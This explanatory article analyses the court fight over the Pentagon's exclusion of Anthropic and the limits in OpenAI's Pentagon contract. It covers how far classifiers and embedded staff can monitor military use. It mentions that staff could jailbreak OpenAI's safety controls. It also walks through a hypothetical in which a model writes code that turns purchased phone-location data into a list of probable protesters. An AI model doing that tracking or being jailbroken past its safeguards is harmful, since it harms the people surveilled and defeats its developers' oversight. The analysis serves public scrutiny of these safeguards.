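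Under these definitions, the Act applies to Anthropic without any accusation of sabotage. The company arranges Claude's design when it trains the model, and if it trains Claude to refuse a task, it declines to allow that use. The wording gives this reading some support, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list and wrote "any person" where section 3252 has "an adversary".

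Katsas therefore focused on how Anthropic shapes its models, while Lin had focused on what the company could do to a model after delivery. Katsas described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of written principles on matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. Anthropic says this training gives Claude a character and values. Each new version the military receives has therefore already been shaped by Anthropic, even though the company cannot change it after delivery.

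The two courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. Lin considered one of those cases, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence. Katsas also wrote that a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Lin noted Amodei's assurance that Anthropic had no objection. Katsas gave the Department more deference because the question involved national security.

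He also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. He held that the Department had satisfied due process by notifying the company promptly after the exclusion and then giving it a fair chance to contest the decision. He rejected the speech claim because he found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. That finding is plausible as an account of the main cause, since Michael's memorandum listed the refusal first among its reasons, but it is harder to reconcile with the memorandum's complaints about the company's statements to the press.

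### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson had already called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing on 19 May, according to Whitford (2026), *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. Her dissent dealt entirely with the meaning of the 2018 Act. She argued that Anthropic did not pose a supply chain risk as Congress had defined it. The case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly reports that she argued the opposite.

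Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation as the majority, also considered the Act's legislative history, and concluded that Congress had aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Read this way, "otherwise manipulate" should cover things that resemble sabotage and malicious code. A usage limit that a supplier writes into a contract and defends in public resembles neither, because the customer knows about it before buying.

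She also objected to the consequences of the majority's "sterilized definition." If "manipulate" just means to arrange or control, then a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Department considers unreasonable is certain to manipulate the product. The word "risk" then adds nothing, and the Act applies to any supplier that insists on an unwelcome term. This is a serious problem for the majority, since nearly all commercial software comes with limits on its use. The Act requires written findings, which offer some protection, but a court that defers heavily on national security will seldom reject them.

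In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have the case reheard by the same panel or by the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of "hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

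The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. These cases show that it is willing to reverse such rulings, but not how often it leaves them in place.

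In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Overturning that temporary order would not undo Lin's final ruling of 27 August, which the government would have to appeal separately. Lin refused to delay her permanent injunction even for seven days.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban, from Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with the company, and from the section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves Claude excluded from the Department's own supply chain.

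### What a supplier risks by keeping a limit

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Lin did not rule on whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and Katsas left it to the Secretary to weigh the risks of a new technology.

A supplier may still refuse to permit all lawful uses, but the possible penalty has grown. Before 2026, a supplier that refused could expect to lose the contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, it can also lose the work it does for the Department through other companies, because the 2018 Act lets an agency bar subcontracts that use the excluded supplier. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It gave these estimates while seeking an injunction, but the government did not rebut them.

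Customers may also stop using Anthropic's products when the law doesn't require it. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin's court that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, or from using it under a general licence to write software for military systems. Yet after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Blank Rome lawyers advised contractors in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor with a large Pentagon contract might well decide that using Claude isn't worth the legal risk.

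A supplier gains little protection by keeping its refusal quiet. Lin's ruling protects a supplier that explains its refusal in public, but under Katsas's reasoning the refusal alone is enough to justify exclusion. Civilian suppliers are also at risk because other agencies can use the 2018 Act.

The Department's threat has practical limits because the Department needs advanced models and only a few companies make them. If several of those companies insisted on the same restriction, excluding them all would hurt the Department badly. But a company that refuses alone is easy to replace once its rivals have accepted the clause.

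The D.C. Circuit's ruling also penalises suppliers for building limits into a model, where they don't depend on the customer's word, because Katsas treated such restrictions as evidence of a supply chain risk. A supplier could try to appear less of a risk by putting its limits only in the contract, but they would then be as hard to enforce as Anthropic's were on classified networks. The Department could still exclude the supplier for refusing to drop them.

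## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and what its clauses allow

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Department of War on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. The next day, OpenAI announced that the agreement protected the two limits the Department had just refused to accept from Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions. It claimed the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments". The clauses OpenAI published help explain why the Department could sign, because they let it use the models "for all lawful purposes", as Hegseth had ordered, and tie the limits to laws and policies that already bind it.

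| Red line announced on 28 February | Clause published the same day | Addition of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | No use to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | None |
| No use for "high-stakes automated decisions" | No use to "assume" other high-stakes decisions if those same rules say a person must approve them | None |
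| No use for "mass domestic surveillance" | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", "as consistent with" the laws and orders it names | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including with "commercially acquired" personal data |

Unlike the red lines, each February clause has conditions. On 2 March, after widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Department added two sentences on surveillance but did not change the wording on weapons or high-stakes decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the hurried deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

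### When the weapons clause applies

The weapons clause restricts the Department's use of the model only where another rule requires human control. It also covers only a model that directs weapons "independently," so it does not apply to one that proposes targets to an officer.

The most important of those other rules is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the quoted phrase has lacked a clear definition. Judgment is also a looser standard than control, since a commander might exercise it just by setting the conditions of an attack in advance.

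Most new autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Emil Michael, who led the Department's talks with Anthropic, is the under secretary for research and engineering.

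Some weapons need no such review, including human-supervised systems that select and destroy incoming missiles on their own to defend a base or a crewed ship. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber operations.

The directive also treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator chooses the targets, even when software has found, identified and ranked them. The operator may choose a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. An officer could therefore approve hundreds of targets suggested by a model, as officers did in the Iran war with software that included Claude, without triggering either the review or OpenAI's clause. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Department should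 treat this targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, because it increasingly decides what to strike and when. Just Security, a law and policy site, adds that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

Suppose the Department wants a model in a data centre to direct missiles against enemy boats in a strait for 12 hours, choosing each boat itself. OpenAI's red line rules this out. Under the directive, the senior officials could approve it, and no other provision would then require a person to control each strike. OpenAI's clause would probably allow it too.

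The clause still adds to existing policy, because OpenAI could call it a breach of contract if the Department ignored its own directive, whereas a supplier normally has no say. The clause also has force wherever a rule requires human control. The clearest case is nuclear weapons, because the Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed it to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use them. The contract also requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, which the directive already required.

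OpenAI relies mainly on its cloud-only deployment, and less on this clause, when it assures the public that its models cannot power autonomous weapons.

### High-stakes decisions

Likewise, the clause on high-stakes decisions bars the model from taking over a decision only if a law, regulation or Department policy already reserves that decision for a person.

Suppose the Department uses a model to help decide which employees lose access to secret files. If a regulation requires an official to approve each revocation, the model cannot decide alone. But the Department might first have the model choose which of 50,000 employees to investigate. If no rule requires a person to approve that step, the model can make that choice alone, even though it may end someone's career. The White House budget office's rules on "high-impact" AI don't apply, because they exclude national security systems.

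Social credit scoring, OpenAI's own example of this red line, is a harder test of the clause because the United States has no federal ban like the EU's. A Pentagon programme that scored people would violate the clause only if it also broke some other law or a rule requiring human approval.

The clause also sets no standard for the approval. An official who signed a list of 300 names in two minutes would have approved it, and the model would arguably not have "assumed" the decision. The cancelled humanities grants showed that an official's name on a notice is weak evidence of who made the choice.

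### What the February wording on surveillance permitted

For intelligence activities, the February text requires any handling of "private information" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, Executive Order 12333 and certain Department directives. It also bars "unconstrained monitoring" of such information about US persons. Almost any rule, such as a limit on how long an office keeps the data, would count as a constraint. The ban's closing words, "as consistent with these authorities", tie it to the same laws. The clause is therefore roughly as strong as those laws, which offer weak protection for data that the government buys.

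The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. In that case, the government had demanded the records from the company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Department, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for location data it buys on the open market.

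FISA requires court approval for certain "electronic surveillance" and defines that term largely by how the government acquires information, for example by intercepting a call. Buying a file from a data broker generally falls outside the definition. In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to FISA, which let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Those foreigners sometimes write to Americans, so the agencies also collect Americans' messages, which intelligence lawyers call incidental collection.

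Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the intelligence work that FISA does not. It lets agencies collect information about US persons for listed reasons under procedures that the attorney general approves, and publicly available information is one permitted category. The Department's 2016 manual on intelligence activities counts anything the public can buy as publicly available, so government lawyers could argue that purchased location records are not "private information". SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that the original wording did not prevent the use of personal data from brokers.

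Under FISA and the executive order, US persons are mainly citizens and permanent residents. The term excludes foreign students, temporary workers and undocumented immigrants, even though they live in the country. OpenAI's later Principles for government customers protect everyone within a government's jurisdiction.

The February text also bars domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The Posse Comitatus Act stops federal troops from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. Congress has allowed it in several statutes, including the Insurrection Act, so the clause leaves the Department with the powers it already had.

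### What the March additions changed

The first March sentence bars the Department from intentionally using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second records that the Department "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through buying or using commercial personal data. Together they address the largest gap in the February text. They also drop the words "mass" and "unconstrained", so the contract covers the surveillance of a single American and on this point goes further than OpenAI's red line.

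Lawyers disagreed about how much the additions achieve. Charlie Bullock, who researches AI law, thought they improved the surveillance terms significantly. Jessica Tillipman, a government-contracts scholar at George Washington University, also thought they were an improvement, but that the word "intentionally" left the government a lot of leeway.

Tillipman's concern has a basis in surveillance law. Section 702 forbids agencies to "intentionally target" anyone in the United States, but agencies have still gathered many Americans' messages because their stated target was a foreigner. The Department could likewise claim that it did not intend to watch the Americans whose data a model processed. OpenAI could reply that its clause limits how the Department uses the AI system, whatever the intent behind collecting the data. An analyst who types an American's name into the model is deliberately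 using it on that person.

The March text opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean that the Department must obey both the law and the ban, or that the ban extends only as far as the law does and so adds almost nothing. OpenAI's reading, the first, is better supported. The law generally allows agencies to buy personal data, so the sentence about commercial data would be pointless if the ban merely repeated the law, and American courts prefer a reading that gives every term some effect.

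Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said that "surveillance" might have its narrow FISA meaning, which does not include analysing purchased data, and that "tracking" and "monitoring" might require watching someone over time. He also questioned why the second sentence records what the Department "understands" instead of prohibiting the conduct. But a party's signed statement of how it understands a term is strong evidence against that party if it later argues for another meaning.

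In response to the wider criticism, OpenAI said the Department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it. This doesn't fully answer the critics, who were worried about bulk analysis of data that the Department may buy legally.

### A million phones and a protest

Suppose a defence office is worried about protests near its bases. It buys location records for the phones of a million US residents and asks the model who attended the protests. The records have no names, only a code for each phone with times and coordinates. The model writes a program that picks out phones that stayed near a protest for at least 20 minutes and finds where each one spends the night. It then matches those locations with a purchased list of householders to give the office a list of probable protesters.

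The Privacy Act of 1974 already restricts the records that federal agencies may keep about how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, including peaceful protest. But the Act exempts records relevant to authorised law enforcement, and an office that guards bases might argue that its records qualify. An office that only wanted to know who opposed the government would have a much weaker case, and the contract's "all lawful purposes" term would not help it.

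If the office does establish a lawful purpose, the February wording does little to stop it. The office could argue that records anyone can buy are not private information. If a court disagreed, the office could argue that its monitoring was not unconstrained, because it had searched only four dates and would delete the results after 90 days. It could also argue that guarding bases is not an intelligence activity, so it doesn't need a foreign intelligence purpose.

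The March wording probably forbids the same search, because the office bought commercial data and deliberately used the model to identify Americans at a protest. Listing who attended a protest is "surveillance" in the ordinary sense, even if the office could argue that one search is not "tracking" or "monitoring". The lack of names in the data would not help the office much, because it asked the model to supply them.

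A narrower request might fall outside the March wording. If the office asked only how many phones were at each protest, it could say that it had surveilled no individual, then match the phones to names later with other software. If it searched only for foreign students on visas, the protections for US persons in the February and March clauses would not cover them.

Suppose an analyst investigating a foreign arms dealer who lives abroad asks the model to map the dealer's contacts from his intercepted messages, and forty of the contacts are Americans. If the agency collected the messages legally, the February wording allows this. The March wording probably does too, because the analyst is deliberately watching the dealer and the Americans appear only through him. The answer is less certain if the analyst then asks the model to summarise everything one of those Americans wrote. The Department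 would call this a search of lawfully collected foreign intelligence. OpenAI could call it deliberate surveillance of an American, and would be right on the ordinary meaning of the words. If the American lives abroad, the Department could add that the surveillance is not "domestic".

OpenAI says the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, cannot use the system under this agreement. It says the Department "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies would not use the services and that serving them would require a new agreement, which Altman described in a post on X as "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract. But the affirmation does not appear in the two sentences of contract language that OpenAI published, so it is unclear whether it binds the Department.

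The exclusion might not cover everyone who does intelligence work, either. Military commands have their own intelligence staffs, and the February clause on "intelligence activities" makes more sense if the parties expected some of them to use the models. An NSA analyst might also ask a colleague at one of these commands to run a search. OpenAI has not ruled out serving the NSA in future. The Intercept (2026) reports that when critics pressed the company in March, Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said she would want to work with the agency if the right safeguards were in place. She also said OpenAI had no obligation to share its contract language.

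### Whether the contract freezes today's law

OpenAI also responded to fears that the government would change the rules. It said the contract refers to the relevant surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so the current standards would apply even if the government later relaxed them. This would be a valuable protection, since a president can rewrite an executive order and the Department its own directives.

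The published clauses support the claim only in the sentence on testing, which cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023. A dated reference usually means the version from that date, so OpenAI has a good argument that the 2023 testing requirements will continue to apply to its models.

The ban on directing autonomous weapons applies where policy "requires" human control, but it doesn't specify the policy as of a particular date. The present tense most naturally refers to the policy in force when the Department uses the model. If the Department dropped such a requirement next year, the ban would narrow accordingly.

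The surveillance clauses are not tied to past versions of the law either. The years in the names of the National Security Act and FISA are part of their titles, and lawyers still use them after Congress amends the statutes. If the contract meant the 1978 text of FISA, it would leave out Section 702, and neither side is likely to have intended that. The contract gives no date for Executive Order 12333, and "applicable" directives are most naturally the ones that apply at the time. An unpublished clause could tie the contract to specific versions of these laws and directives, but OpenAI has not quoted one.

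On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS. One aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) described a sweeping revision of the Biden administration's safeguards on military AI. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) warned against shortening tests or reducing commanders' ability to exercise human judgment. The update was due by 3 September. It was still pending in late July, according to Just Security.

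If a new directive requires less testing, OpenAI can insist on the 2023 standard because the contract names it. The Department could reply that the new directive cancels the 2023 version, just as the 2023 version cancelled the 2012 one. OpenAI's position would be stronger, since two parties can agree to keep following an old standard and the contract has little other reason to include the directive's date. But OpenAI would also have to find out whether the Department had followed the 2023 standard. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

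Even a complete freeze would preserve a directive that lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons and lets the Deputy Secretary waive their review.

### The unpublished text and later agreements

OpenAI has published only a few paragraphs of a much longer contract. Definitions or an order-of-precedence clause in the unpublished text could strengthen or weaken every limit discussed here. Reporters used a freedom of information lawsuit to obtain more than 400 pages of the Pentagon's contract papers with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February whose "System Oversight" section the government blacked out entirely.

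OpenAI told The Intercept in September that its restrictions "are also reflected in our signed agreement", and it listed all three red lines without conditions. The statement is probably a loose summary of the published clauses, which are conditional. If the contract did contain unconditional bans, it would be much stronger than those clauses, and OpenAI would have published its weaker terms while trying to reassure the public, which seems unlikely.

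Another document from the lawsuit caused a dispute about what OpenAI had signed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract version numbered P00003 included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. OpenAI said that the Department had proposed the phrase in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it and that the final contract left it out. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The request for the documents had excluded drafts, and none of the released papers was marked as one. OpenAI's account may still be correct. Even if it is not, a later amendment could have replaced the phrase, because the document predates the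 published clauses by three weeks.

The published clauses may also be out of date. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reports that the War Department announced new agreements for its classified networks on 1 May. The department named OpenAI among eight suppliers and gave the purpose as "lawful operational use". If OpenAI's May agreement replaced the earlier one, the February and March limits still apply only if the parties carried them over.

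There is no public sign of an agreement for the NSA to use OpenAI's models in its intelligence work. In August the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). This was for a voluntary government programme that tests models' abilities, which is different from running them on intercepted messages. The official did not name the companies taking part.

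Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch and a close partner of the NSA, when it announced the exclusion of intelligence agencies on 2 March. Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, used to run Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. Cyber Command is a military command, so the contract does not contradict OpenAI's statement, and the exclusion would not stop Cyber Command from using the models. Directive 3000.09 does not cover Cyber Command's autonomous cyber operations either.

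## OpenAI's technical controls and its right to end the contract

The gaps in OpenAI's contract would matter less if the company could monitor how the Department uses its models and stop any use that crossed a red line. In its statement of 28 February, OpenAI wrote that its deployment would let it "independently verify" compliance. It cited four safeguards: the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI controls the safety stack (its name for the technical controls around a deployed model), OpenAI employees with security clearances work with the military, and OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Department violates it.

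Verification is independent only if OpenAI can discover a breach without the Department admitting it. Anthropic could not do that with Claude Gov, so OpenAI's arrangement would be a real improvement if it works as described.

### Cloud-only deployment and autonomous weapons

A frontier model needs several data-centre processors, each of which can draw 700 watts or more. A small attack drone does not have the space or battery power for them. If the model runs in a data centre, the drone has to send its camera images over a radio or satellite link and wait for a reply, and an enemy can jam that link. Drone makers in Ukraine therefore install small target-recognition programs on the drone, so it can finish an attack after losing contact.

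Cloud-only deployment keeps OpenAI's models out of that role, and delay rules them out for some others. A truck moving at 60 km/h travels nearly 170 metres in the ten seconds that a large model might take to study an image, so a remote model would be poorly suited to guiding a weapon in the last moments of an attack.

OpenAI draws a much broader conclusion, that powering fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment". That is wrong under the usual definition, which depends on whether a human intervenes after someone activates the weapon, not on where the model runs. Suppose a surveillance aircraft sends images to a data centre, where a model identifies an object as a parked rocket launcher. Software forwards the coordinates to a missile battery, which fires without an officer's approval. The missile guides itself to the coordinates and needs no link after launch. The model selected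 the target from the data centre, and no human intervened.

The US military already has most of the parts of such a system. In the Iran war, Claude helped identify targets from inside the Maven system, and officers approved the strikes. Removing the officers would not change where the model runs. OpenAI could reply that no sensible commander would rely on a link that an enemy can jam. That is a good argument if the enemy is China or Russia, but a weaker one if the enemy cannot disrupt American communications.

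Cloud-only deployment also keeps the model itself off the drone, but an engineer could still use the model to write or test the small program that the drone carries. The Intercept found that the 2025 prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all mention refining models for "autonomous systems", a term that includes unarmed vehicles as well as weapons.

Cloud-only deployment doesn't help prevent surveillance, which is done in data centres anyway. OpenAI seems to agree, because it lists cloud-only deployment among its reasons for confidence about weapons but omits it from the matching answer on surveillance.

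### What a classifier on a classified network can observe

Running the model in a data centre lets OpenAI place classifiers between the user and the model. On an ordinary account, OpenAI's staff can read what a classifier flags. A classified network is cut off from the public internet, so a flagged prompt has to be read inside the network by someone with a clearance.

OpenAI has not said publicly who may read the logs, how long they are kept or whether the Department can withhold some. Anthropic could not see Claude Gov's risk scores. If OpenAI likewise cannot read its classifiers' alerts, they may help the Department supervise itself, but OpenAI cannot use them to verify anything.

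Even with full access to the logs, OpenAI would lack facts that determine whether a use crosses a red line.

| Red line | What a classifier could see | What OpenAI would also need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Images or coordinates going in, a ranked list of targets coming out | Whether an officer approves each target before a weapon receives it |
| Mass domestic surveillance | Location records, names, or a program for searching them | Whose records they are, why the office wants them and how many it will search |
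| High-stakes automated decisions | A personnel file and a recommendation | Whether an official reviews the recommendation before anyone acts on it |

A classifier may be unable to tell an analyst's purpose from a request. Suppose an analyst uploads phone-location records from around a naval base in Virginia and asks which phones came back to the main gate on three nights. The analyst may be testing whether foreign spies could use purchased data to follow sailors who have agreed to take part, or may be looking for people who picket the base. The records, question and answer could be identical in both cases. Training the classifier to look for illegal requests would not help, because the purchase and the analysis may both be legal.

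The classifier may also have access to only a small part of the work. In the search of a million phones described earlier, the model writes a program for the office to run on its own computers. The classifier could check the program, but not the records or the resulting list of names. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, conceded a related limit in Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*: the company "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets". She said the contract still prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

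A classifier could at least recognise that an analyst had loaded a large set of American location records and refer the case to a person, who would ask what the records were for. Nothing public shows that the analyst would have to answer. For weapons, OpenAI could avoid having to judge intent by refusing to connect its models to any software that fires weapons. That would be a stronger control than a classifier, but OpenAI has not said whether its safety stack includes it.

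### Can the Department overrule a refusal?

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack, but it also agreed that the Department may use its models for all lawful purposes. Jessica Tillipman, a government-contracts scholar, asks in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026) which provision prevails if the stack blocks a lawful use. The answer depends on contract language that nobody has published.

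The published text gives OpenAI some support because it allows lawful uses "consistent with", among other things, "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could argue that its classifiers are such a protocol. The Department could answer that the phrase means its own procedures, and that a filter OpenAI had recently changed would not be well established.

According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman gave his staff a firmer assurance on 27 February, when he told them that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. This was his account of the Department's position, and it does not appear in any published clause. The Department's draft request for "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI says it rejected, shows that at least some officials wanted fewer refusals.

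If the promise holds, OpenAI has more practical control than Anthropic did. Tillipman points out the irony that the Department punished Anthropic for trying to constrain the military, then signed with a company that says it can update its controls at will. The Department may have found a model's occasional refusals easier to accept than a written ban, because an analyst can reword a refused request or use another supplier's model.

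Transformer adds that the Department's staff could probably jailbreak OpenAI's controls, meaning find wording that gets past them. It cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which says it found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. Staff probably could jailbreak the controls, but an official who did so to search Americans' records would create good evidence that the surveillance was intentional, as it must be to breach the March clause. This evidence would deter officials only if OpenAI could read the logs.

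Altman described his leverage as commercial. He told staff on 3 March that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026). Since then, the D.C. Circuit has treated restrictions that Anthropic trained into Claude as evidence of a supply chain risk. OpenAI's best technical control could therefore lead to its being labelled a supply chain risk too, if the Department objected strongly enough to its models' refusals.

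### OpenAI's staff inside the military

An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February provides for company engineers to help government employees set up and use the system. According to The Intercept, the engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. OpenAI says safety researchers with security clearances will also be "in the loop".

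Embedded engineers could give OpenAI the context its classifiers lack. An engineer working beside the analysts may learn that nobody checks the target list before it goes out, which no prompt would reveal. Transformer, which is otherwise very critical of the deal, grants that embedded engineers arguably give OpenAI more visibility than Anthropic would have had.

The Department largely controls what they see. A security clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets, but the official who holds the information must also decide that the person needs it for their work. An engineer who comes to fix slow software may have no need to know whose phones an office is searching.

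People also cannot directly monitor this much use. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) quotes the Department's claim that 1.3 million employees had generated "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. The figure is not specific to OpenAI or to classified networks, but even 20 million prompts would average about 130,000 a day. At that scale, staff "in the loop" could read only a small sample, and they would need the classifiers to choose it.

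An engineer who did find a breach might struggle to report it. Telling an uncleared colleague about a secret operation is a crime, so OpenAI's executives could hear the details only if they had the right clearance and a need to know. Federal law protects employees of defence contractors who tell Congress or an inspector general about certain wrongdoing, such as a violation of law related to a contract. An engineer who reported a use that they thought was lawful but crossed OpenAI's red line would have a weaker claim to this protection.

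It would be even harder for OpenAI to refuse. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He said the Department would listen to OpenAI's expertise about suitable applications but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. That division of labour is reasonable for most purposes, but not when an operational decision is itself the breach, for example if a commander stops requiring officers to approve the model's targets. An engineer could decline to help and OpenAI could withdraw its staff, but neither step would necessarily stop the model.

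The engineers also have an awkward double role, since their main job is to make the deployment succeed. They know that a single question about the Venezuela raid counted against Anthropic with the Department.

### What a contractor can do when the government breaks a contract

OpenAI wrote that, "as with any contract", it could end the agreement if the Department broke it. In ordinary business contracts, a serious breach by one side usually lets the other end the contract, but most US government contracts work differently.

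The standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" while a dispute is pending. In theory, a contractor can stop work if the government commits a serious enough breach, such as persistently failing to pay, but this is very risky. If a court later finds that the breach was not serious enough, the contractor is in default and may have to cover the cost of a replacement. The Department can also use a version of the clause that further limits the contractor's ability to stop work. The government can usually end a contract whenever it likes.

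A contractor that alleges a breach first files a claim with the contracting officer, who works for the agency it is accusing. It can then appeal to a special board or to the Court of Federal Claims, but the appeal may take years. These bodies mainly award money and seldom order an agency to change its conduct. OpenAI would have trouble proving a financial loss from surveillance of other people. The model might also keep running throughout the dispute.

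OpenAI probably did not sign a contract of this kind. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists the company's 2025 prototype award as an Other Transaction Agreement, which Congress allows for research, prototypes and some production outside normal procurement law. The 27 February amendment appears to belong to the same deal, so the red-line clauses are most likely part of an Other Transaction Agreement. The type of agreement OpenAI signed in May is not public.

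This could help OpenAI, because the standard disputes clause does not apply automatically and the parties can negotiate almost any terms. They might have agreed that OpenAI can suspend service as soon as it suspects a breach, or they might have copied the standard clause's duty to keep performing. Tillipman notes that the provisions on notice, cure and dispute resolution remain undisclosed. A cure provision gives the party in breach time to fix the problem. With a 30-day cure period, the Department could run a forbidden search, stop when OpenAI complained and keep the list of names. OpenAI might then have no right to terminate.

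OpenAI would also have to show a breach. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues from Supreme Court precedent that "lawful purposes" means purposes that are lawful at the time the Department uses the model. If the law loosens, a breach would therefore be harder to show.

Secrecy makes proof harder. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two companies said they had failed to deliver a stealth aircraft partly because the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The courts could not examine that defence without exposing military secrets, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they were when the lawsuit began. If OpenAI sued over a secret surveillance programme, the government could object that a trial would reveal it, and a court might well decline to decide who had broken the contract.

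The outcome could then depend on who physically controlled the model. Anthropic could not shut Claude Gov down, although the Department accused it of having that power. OpenAI says it runs the safety stack, but it has not said whether it can switch its model off without help from the Department or the data centre's operator. The ability to do so would be more useful than the legal right to terminate the contract.

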